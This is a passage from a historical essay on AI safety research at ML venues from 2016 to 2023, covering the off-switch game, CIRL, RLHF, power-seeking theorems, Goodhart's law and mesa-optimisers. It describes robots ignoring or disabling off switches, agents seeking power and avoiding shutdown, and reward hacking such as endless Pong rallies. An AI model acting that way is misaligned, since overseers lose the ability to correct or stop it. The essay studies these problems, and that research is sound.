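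A reader of the summary alone would have thought the workshop was about reliability. One recipient, Sébastien Destercke, forwarded the call to a mailing list for researchers on imprecise probability and recommended it for "the robustness aspects". The workshop was easy to submit to, with papers of up to four pages and no anonymous review.

### Aligned Artificial Intelligence

Four months later, the organisers put alignment in the title of a NIPS workshop, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, held on 9 December 2017. Dragan and David Krueger joined Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud as organisers. In their summary, they left out the earlier examples of cars and surgeons and began by arguing that an autonomous agent must be "aligned with the objectives of its stakeholders".

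To support this, they wrote that misaligned incentives are a familiar problem among human agents, so we should expect similar trouble with artificial ones, and that reinforcement learning agents already "hack" their reward functions. This was a clever way to introduce the subject, because economists had studied badly designed incentives for decades and readers could take the problem seriously without having any view about superintelligence.

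The programme also changed, with talks by Paul Christiano on learning from human feedback and Leike on learning reward functions. Satinder Singh discussed how a system should ask people about possible side effects. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, compared alignment to incomplete contracting. Neither the parties to a contract nor the designer of a reward function can specify what should happen in every case. The day ended with a discussion of "Open Problems in AI Alignment".

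Some speakers also returned to the same subjects. Anqi Liu spoke in both 2016 and 2017 about covariate shift, a form of distributional shift. Goodfellow's 2016 talk was "Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training", and his 2017 talk was "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI". At another workshop in January 2019, he gave a talk called "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety". The talks may have differed a good deal, but their titles show that one speciality could easily be presented as reliability, alignment or safety work.

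### Safe Machine Learning

ICLR first hosted workshops on particular topics in 2019. One of them, "Safe Machine Learning", took place in New Orleans on 6 May. Four of its eight organisers worked at DeepMind, including Krakovna and Silvia Chiappa. The organisers arranged the day around three categories that Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini had proposed in the first post on DeepMind's safety blog. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* had introduced the scheme to readers of the AI Alignment Forum in September 2018.

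Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can illustrate all three. Rewarding the robot for using bleach is a failure of specification. If it learned to clean in a factory and then washes a dog in an office, it lacks robustness. If nobody can tell why it is approaching the dog, or switch it off in time, assurance has failed.

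The full list of topics for ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop includes four of the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016): reward hacking, side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift (listed as "adaptation"). It does not mention scalable oversight by name. It also includes shutdown, under "interruptibility", where the organisers applied an argument much like Omohundro's to ordinary reinforcement learning.

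The list also includes fairness and privacy. Amodei and colleagues had treated these as related problems outside their subject, so the 2019 organisers were using a wider definition of safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the three categories to introduce AI safety to its readers.

The organisers also discussed future systems more openly than their predecessors had. They expected many problems to get worse as systems became more advanced, and one of their stated aims was to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety.

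| Workshop | Main themes | Applications named | Alignment and reward hacking in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016 | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | Autonomous driving, surgical assistants | Neither named |
| NIPS 2016 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring | Self-driving cars, surgical assistants | Value learning in the call, but not in the conference's description |
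| ICML 2017 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation | Self-driving cars, surgical assistants | Both in the list of sample questions |
| NIPS 2017 | Learning rewards, reliable engineering, limited information and rationality | None | Alignment in the title, reward hacking in the summary |
| ICLR 2019 | Specification, robustness, assurance | Health care, hiring, lending, criminal risk assessment | Value alignment in the summary, reward hacking in the topic list |

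None of the five calls mentions human extinction.

The reviewers listed on the website of the SafeML workshop at ICLR 2019 included Christiano and Leike as well as specialists in adversarial examples, fairness and privacy, so an alignment paper could be reviewed by someone who knew the subject. The organisers first asked for four-page abstracts with named authors, but later switched to anonymous review and allowed up to eight pages. These changes brought the workshop closer to main-conference practice, although it still had no formal proceedings.

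*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) recorded 35 accepted papers and about 100 attendees. Five of the papers were on long-term safety or value alignment. Of the 30 near-term papers, 14 were on adversarial examples, five on interpretability, three on safe reinforcement learning, three on other kinds of robustness, two on fairness, two on verification and one on privacy. Half of the near-term submissions were also about adversarial examples, so the imbalance existed before review.

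The five long-term papers were quite different. Krueger and colleagues showed that some agents have an incentive to change the problem they face instead of solving it. In Krakovna's example, a household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and it can make the prediction easier by waking the owner early. Krueger and colleagues produced this kind of behaviour in experiments and showed how to avoid it.

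Ryan Carey tested quantilization, an idea Taylor had developed at MIRI. A normal agent picks whichever action scores highest. A quantilizing agent starts from actions that a person might plausibly take and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of them. Suppose there are 1,000 such actions, all equally likely, and one is a cheat with an enormous score. The normal agent always cheats. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% chooses among 100 actions, so it cheats one time in 100. In general, picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was originally, which is ten times in this example.

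Carey altered three standard test environments, including a pinball game, so that the reward the agent received differed from the true reward. The quantilizing agent avoided exploiting the difference and earned more true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that only imitated people.

Vanessa Kosoy studied traps, situations an agent can't recover from. Her algorithm avoids them by leaving some decisions to an adviser, and its average loss per step relative to ideal behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. Zac Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few simple grid worlds and tested whether they avoided catastrophes in new ones. Combining several models helped, as did training a separate model to block dangerous actions.

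In the fifth paper, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments make AI companies buy regulation from private regulators, which the governments would license and oversee. The paper had no algorithm and little experimental work for a main-conference reviewer to assess.

### Other meetings in 2019

The broader AI conferences also held safety workshops, which drew more engineers and more people working on ethics. The SafeAI workshop at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January included 22 papers. CSER, which helped organise it, lists sessions on automated driving and on "AGI safety" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). An IBM team won the best-paper award for a way to detect backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model during training.

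The AISafety workshop at IJCAI in Macao in August 2019 formally published its papers as *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019). The editors came from universities, the French atomic energy commission, the defence company Thales and the Future of Life Institute. According to the bibliography dblp, the papers included one by Krakovna and colleagues on penalising side effects.

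ICML 2019 included an introductory lecture, or tutorial, on safety: Chiappa and Leike's *Safe Machine Learning*. It covered specification, robustness and assurance, with a particular focus, according to ICML's summary, on fairness and the alignment of reinforcement learning agents. These two subjects are related because in both the system is trained on an imperfect substitute for what people want, such as biased historical decisions or a badly chosen reward.

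One listener wrote in the blog post *[ICML 2019] Day 1* (2019), "Not many takeaways for me on this one", apart from the lesson that reinforcement learning is tricky and buggy. The listener thought exploited rewards were easy to spot in computer games, but wrote "good luck!" about spotting them in more abstract applications.

### Did the broad titles bring in new people?

The ICLR workshop's broad title seems to have mostly attracted work that already existed. Adversarial examples accounted for 40% of the accepted papers and long-term safety for 14%. The *Accepted papers* list includes three that Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh co-wrote, all on robustness, and the titles don't suggest that the workshop had changed their subject.

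Most of the long-term papers came from people who were already involved. Krueger had helped organise the 2017 workshop. His co-author Leike had spoken there, as had Gillian Hadfield and Kenton's co-author Owain Evans. Carey and Kosoy had done research with MIRI. The group did widen a little to include a few co-authors better known for ordinary machine learning, such as Yarin Gal of Oxford.

Some safety researchers moved towards the mainstream through robustness, which let them work on safety and still publish in the main programme. Hadfield-Menell gave an invited talk at ICLR on formalising value alignment, but his paper there was about adversarial training. Dan Hendrycks, who later wrote one of the field's main research agendas, also had a paper there, on robustness.

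If the workshops aimed to get long-term research from people who had not done it before, there is little sign that they had succeeded by 2019. They did better at giving alignment researchers an audience and suitable reviewers. However, a list of papers can't show whether anyone in the audience changed their mind. A robustness researcher who heard about value alignment in 2019 might have started working on it two years later.

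Even without bringing in new researchers, the robustness papers could have helped with long-term problems if their methods carried over. Krakovna reports that an ICLR panel discussed this and mainly concluded that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. The panel also heard an argument that adversarial robustness would help, because an agent that exploits a faulty reward function has in effect found an adversarial example for it. It was also warned that near-term and long-term problems are often similar, but their solutions "might not transfer well".

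A typical defence against adversarial examples trains a model to give the same answer for an input x and for every altered version x + δ, where the size of the alteration, ‖δ‖, is at most a fixed small limit ε. This defence is designed for an attacker who changes a few pixels in a photograph. An agent looking for errors in its reward function has no such limit and can enter any situation within its reach. For example, a reward function that is unaffected by small changes to the camera image may still give full reward to a cleaning robot that has turned its camera off. Goodfellow urged researchers at the workshop to look beyond small alterations.

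## The first main-conference papers, 2016 to 2021

Main-conference submissions, unlike workshop papers, had to convince reviewers who worked on reinforcement learning or robotics and might never have thought about safety. They needed either a precisely defined model with a theorem about it, or an experiment with a baseline method run on the same task for comparison. The best-known early papers modeled the misspecified goal as a two-player game, turned human oversight into a training method, and formalized the idea that agents resist shutdown as a theorem.

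### A game with a hidden reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley (2016), described two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to give robots the right goals. In this existing method, a program watches someone act, assumes that the person is acting more or less optimally, and works out what reward would explain the behaviour. First, a robot that watches people make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, but the method could teach it to want coffee for itself. Second, people teach badly when they simply do a task well. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

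Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, aᴴ and aᴿ. Both then receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot therefore gets more reward if it learns about θ, and the human gets more by teaching it, although neither is rewarded separately for learning or teaching.

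The authors proved that this game reduces to a standard planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything relevant. For the best joint behaviour, the robot needs to keep track of only the current state and its current beliefs about θ. They also proved that an expert demonstration can be a bad lesson, using an example about office supplies. (Readers of Bostrom would have noticed the paperclips.)

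The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

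The experiment used a simulated robot on a grid, with another program playing the human. The "expert" human walked straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while the "teaching" human also visited other good places on the way. Over 500 randomly chosen reward settings, the robot learned more from the teaching human on all three measures.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" opens with Wiener's 1960 warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose. It also mentions King Midas and cites Bostrom on the long-term importance of the problem.

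NIPS (2016) published the four reviews, and none of them discusses safety. The reviewers mostly liked the model. One called it a "general unifying framework", and another thought it could have practical impact. They were less impressed by the mathematics, which one found "quite straightforward" and another not "particularly deep". The fourth reviewer doubted the paper's novelty and technical quality, and thought the proof of the main reduction was "either wrong or not clear enough". The first wanted an experiment with real data.

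No reviewer asked for cuts to the warnings about misdirected machines, and one wanted more about King Midas because some readers might not know the story. The safety motive seems not to have affected the reviewers' judgement of the paper, which they assessed as a model of how people and robots can cooperate. Outside the conference, safety researchers recognised the paper as safety research. Krakovna's report on the meeting, published by the Future of Life Institute, listed it among the papers relevant to long-term safety. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) kept the phrase "value alignment problem" but put the work under "reward learning".

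### The off-switch game

The same four authors then applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which they presented at IJCAI in 2017. Earlier work on corrigibility had at best made an agent indifferent to its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* showed that an agent could have a positive reason to leave the switch alone. It cited Omohundro and "Corrigibility", and quoted a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing had suggested "turning off the power at strategic moments".

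The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A human who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot decides alone, the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

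Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the average harm the human prevents.

This reasoning holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and the human is competent. If the robot is certain that U is +10, waiting for a perfect human is no better than acting, and waiting for a human who sometimes presses the switch by mistake is worse. If the robot is uncertain and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 9.2e, which is more than the 2.8 from acting immediately as long as e is below about 35%.

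| Robot's belief about U | How often the human chooses wrongly | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −8 | Never | 2.8 | 6 |
| +10 or −8 | 20% of the time | 2.8 | 4.16 |
| +10 or −8 | 50% of the time | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Certainly +10 | Never | 10 | 10 |
| Certainly +10 | 20% of the time | 10 | 8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people err mainly when little is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the advantage of waiting is

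Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's choices closely follow U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

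A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off button. The paper also warns that designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In its simulations, uncertainty made the robot less useful when it had more actions to choose from.

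They noted that the game is also limited because the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

### What if the robot's model is wrong?

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U, though uncertain, are correct as far as they go. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that people need an off switch most when this assumption fails. (CIRL is the usual abbreviation for the Berkeley game.)

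In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, which subtracts 2.5 points from the human's average result. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative.

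An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more, so it ignores the order to shut down. It is still unsure about θ, but the risky action looks better than shutdown under every possibility it considers.

Hard-wiring the robot to obey a shutdown order works better. The human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that chooses the risky one. This earns 1 point in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route where the switch doesn't work, the loss returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down has much the same problem as in "Corrigibility". Even a reward that exactly offsets what the robot loses by shutting down works only if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off.

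The closest thing to a reply from the Berkeley side was an earlier proposal by Milli and colleagues to have the robot obey for a trial period while it checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, the robot obeys from then on. Carey answered that some errors would pass this test. Suppose a robot mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. It correctly predicts that the human will choose "that action" every time, passes the test, and then carries out the bad version indefinitely.

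Carey was right that the theorem gives no protection against this kind of mistake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the case of wrong models to future work. The criticism limits what the theorem guarantees but does not show that it is false. Carey did not reject the game either. Carey recommended a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thought researchers could describe such a system within the same framework.

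Much of the later research dealt with human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop connected with MIRI, worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and found that it depends on only five statistics. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original game, found a much faster way to solve the general game that also allows for humans who don't act rationally.

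The subject is still active. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, again found that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a reason why a robot may never learn what people want by watching them. If every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, the robot can't rule out the second goal by watching someone pursue the first, however confident it is in the person's skill. For example, someone who wants tea and someone who would accept any hot drink may both put the kettle on.

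### Learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took a more practical approach to scalable oversight, one of the five problems described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Christiano and Amodei, who had co-written the 2016 paper, worked on it with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. The experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games, both standard tests in reinforcement learning.

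People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't demonstrate or define. For example, they can't demonstrate movements for a robot whose body is unlike a human's. These agents also need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to score in full. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and rewarded the agent according to those predictions.

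The agent practises, and the system picks out pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A person watches both and says which is better, or that they are equal, or that it is impossible to tell. The reward model learns from the answers while the agent goes on practising for the predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare. The model turns its predicted rewards into a probability that the person will prefer clip 1:

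P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts over clips 1 and 2. If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will prefer clip 1. Chess ratings are used in much the same way to predict who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. Training penalises the model by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

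"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) compared agents that learned a reward from comparisons of video clips with agents trained on the true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the first group nearly matched the second after 700 human comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons from artificial raters that always preferred the clip with more true reward, the first group did slightly better than the second. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

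The Atari results were more mixed. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. With artificial raters, the agents matched or nearly matched the baseline on BeamRider and Pong, but did not reach it on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human raters, the agent failed to beat the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But on the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent beat the baseline.

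In the most memorable result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, so the result had no baseline, but the task was closer to the situation the method was meant for. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, although contractors had given it for most of the other tasks.

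"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that a day of computing for an Atari game cost about $25 and that five hours of human comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so human feedback was no longer far more expensive than the rest of the training.

Reward hacking, a familiar safety problem, appeared when the researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. If they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" when they described this behavior, and their paper uses it as evidence that people need to give feedback throughout training.

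NIPS (2017) published three reviews of the paper, none of which mentions safety. The first reviewer recommended acceptance, praised the experiments and predicted "a lot of attention from the community". The second considered the work a trivial extension of older methods to harder tasks. The third found it clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and didn't believe the explanation for why agents outperformed those trained on the true reward.

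The criticism of the paper's novelty was fair but incomplete. The paper describes its method as following earlier work on learning from preferences, and its main contribution as scale. But it needed to show scale, because human oversight is of little use for safety if it becomes too expensive as systems grow.

### How later users described the method

Chatbot developers replaced the video clips with written answers. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way in 2022, and ChatGPT later that year. People compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The formula is the same, except that each answer gets one score instead of a total over many steps. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

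Christiano and colleagues stated a safety motive only briefly in their 2017 paper. In the introduction, they wrote that the difficulty of specifying rewards "underlies recent concerns about misalignment", citing Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". At the end, they hoped that powerful systems would serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Their abstract mentions neither safety nor misalignment. In it, they claimed to produce complex behaviour with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions in the preprint, and about 0.1% in the version NIPS published. The conference's keywords for the paper include robotics, game playing and preference learning, but not safety.

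Other researchers emphasized the method's practical benefit. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, calls comparisons a more natural thing to ask of people and says that the method "drastically reduces human effort". *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, makes the same case and presents the work as a way to bring human preferences into reinforcement learning. It warns that people's irrational choices could mislead the reward model, but treats the method as a way to make learning more efficient.

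"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) listed four requirements for its method: it should work on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts teach, scale to large problems and need little feedback. An engineer could want all four without worrying about misalignment. This helped the method spread, but it also meant that people could learn and use it without learning why it was developed.

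### Power as a theorem

By 2020, some conference reviewers were discussing safety directly. "Consequences of Misaligned AI" presented a simplified model in which an agent whose reward omits something people care about can do arbitrarily badly by their standards. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) called the topic important and credited the paper with trying to give Russell's ideas "a concrete theoretical model". Reviewers of "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks", by Krakovna and colleagues, worried that the experiments used only grid worlds. They agreed to accept the paper after the authors promised changes, according to the summary that NeurIPS (2020) published.

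Alexander Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, presented a more ambitious theorem on LessWrong. His post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, explained a preprint he had written with others. It concerned Omohundro's claim that agents with very different goals would all try to survive and gain resources. Well-known AI researchers had debated the claim in public in 2019, and some thought it came from imagining that machines have human drives. One commenter on Turner's post wrote that the lack of anything rigorous "to build on or criticize" was a big reason the rest of the field had been reluctant to engage.

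Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced the informal argument with a mathematical one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021. They studied Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy is optimal if no other policy outperforms it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

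They defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*(s, γ) is the most total reward an agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent no longer has any control over it. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into a typical reward per step.

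Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2 per step, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent states picks the better one and can expect 2/3. With three, it can expect 3/4.

In Turner's example from the post, an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Whichever it picks lasts forever. Taking the candy leaves the agent with a power of 1/2, while waiting leaves it with 2/3 if it cares mostly about the long run. Waiting is also the best move for two thirds of reward functions, because two of the three possible outcomes require it.

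"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a more general result without assuming that rewards are random in this way. It starts with any reward function and considers the different ways to shuffle its rewards among the states. If the three endings are worth 5, 3 and 1, there are six ways to assign these values. Candy gets the 5 in only two of them, so waiting is best in the other four. Under certain symmetry conditions, the side with more options is best for at least half of all such shuffles, which is what "tend to" means in the title.

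The theorem applies easily to shutdown, which a designer can represent as a single state that the agent never leaves. If the agent could instead end up in many other states, and it maximises its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. The paper's example is Pac-Man with its usual rules but without its usual score. Touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings, so avoiding the ghost is best under most reward functions.

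### What the theorem doesn't prove

Turner and colleagues caution that this result applies only to optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent sees everything, and that real training rarely produces an optimal policy. The result also does not show that an agent seeking power would take it from people. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

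Gaining power also isn't always the best move. In one of the paper's examples, with random rewards, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north-east is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions.

A result about most reward functions is also weak evidence about the ones people choose, since designers usually try to specify a good reward, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Turner replied with an analogy in the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. If you had good reason to think that typing random characters would usually make your computer explode, you wouldn't calmly start typing your thesis. This is a good argument for finding out more before building powerful agents, but it doesn't establish how likely a carefully chosen reward is to cause trouble.

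In a long review under the forum post, John Wentworth accepted the definition of power as basically correct but objected that the model treats the whole world as one indivisible state, which makes it hard to talk about resources or about two agents competing for the same thing. Turner answered "You're right", and later added that few reviewers of academic papers showed such a clear grasp of the work.

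Safety researchers usually called strategies that help with many goals "instrumentally convergent". Turner switched to "robustly instrumental" after Andrew Critch, a coauthor, asked what exactly was converging, but the conference paper went back to "convergently instrumental". The paper makes the old concern precise and discusses shutdown and the risk of AI disempowering people quite openly, although the keywords NeurIPS lists for it are only theory, reinforcement learning and planning.

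Turner later lost confidence in the result's relevance. In May 2023 he added a note to the post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because he thought it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward does. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but in actual training reward is a signal for adjusting a neural network, and the finished network may pursue something else or nothing in particular. If so, we can't work out how many trained systems would try to survive by counting the reward functions that favour survival.

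A follow-up by Turner and a colleague, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. It instead considers decision-making processes that someone can steer towards different outcomes by changing their settings, such as the reward used in training. If most of those outcomes involve staying alive or keeping options open, most settings will lead to such an outcome. This covers some agents that learn imperfectly, and Turner considered its treatment of reward more realistic. Even so, the 2023 note directs readers first to another of Turner's forum posts, "Reward is not the optimization target", rather than to either conference paper.

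## From forum posts to arXiv, 2018 to 2023

Turner presented the power-seeking theorem on LessWrong as well as at NeurIPS. Many other alignment ideas stayed on the forums, where few machine learning researchers were likely to see them. Turning a forum post into an arXiv paper could take longer than writing the post, and the idea often changed in the process.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, posted "Goodhart Taxonomy" on LessWrong on 30 December 2017, according to the EA Forum. Garrabrant argued that Goodhart's law, which Amodei and colleagues had linked to reward hacking, covers at least four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target. Three months later, in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant announced that David Manheim had helped turn the post into a preprint.

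Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, kept the post's four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure M equals the true goal G plus random error, then whoever picks the highest M also picks large errors. If G and the error follow the same distribution, with an average of zero, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone and describes this type as the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid it. Both claims are right in a way, because a careful selector can expect 2 instead of 4 but still can't tell which candidates were lucky.

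In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop tracking the damage when the damage is worst. Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without helping them learn more. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

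The preprint added equations, causal diagrams and subcategories. For example, it divides the extremal type into cases where the model was too simple and cases where the world behaves differently at the extremes. The analysis centers on a "regulator" who acts on a metric, and most of the examples come from public policy, schools and weather. AI alignment appears mainly in the introduction and conclusion, and an economist with no interest in AI could use nearly all of the paper.

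Manheim later estimated that he, Garrabrant and several people who helped with editing spent about 100 hours in total on the conversion, in addition to roughly 50 hours of discussion around the post. By his count in 2022, other authors had cited the preprint seven times in its first year and about 50 times since. Nobody knows how often they would have cited the post instead, but the preprint reached people outside alignment research. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) draws on it to discuss the harm that businesses do by relying too heavily on metrics.

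The taxonomy also proved useful for studying the reward models behind chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a good example of the causal type. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the chatbot then writes longer answers that are no better. The researchers expected causal and regressional effects to look alike in their data, so the types are easier to separate in theory than in an experiment. Researchers still use the taxonomy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the extremal label to 2,243 runs in which an agent's hollow code satisfied an automatic check.

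However, listing the ways measures fail does not show how badly a powerful AI would fail. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that neither Manheim and Garrabrant nor several later papers on Goodhart's law tried to identify which models are informative about cases severe enough to cause extinction.

### Learned goals and a misplaced coin

By 2016 people were discussing online whether training might produce systems with goals of their own, which they called "optimization daemons", among other names. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues hoped to replace that name because it made the systems sound too human. MIRI supported the work, and Garrabrant was one of the five authors.

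Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one. In machine learning, the training process is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well. It might find a network that also searches, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*) and its objective the mesa-objective.

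The mesa-objective arises during training rather than being written by a programmer. Training selects networks only for how well they do on the training examples, and several objectives may do equally well there. For example, an agent might learn to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects, the agent may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door.

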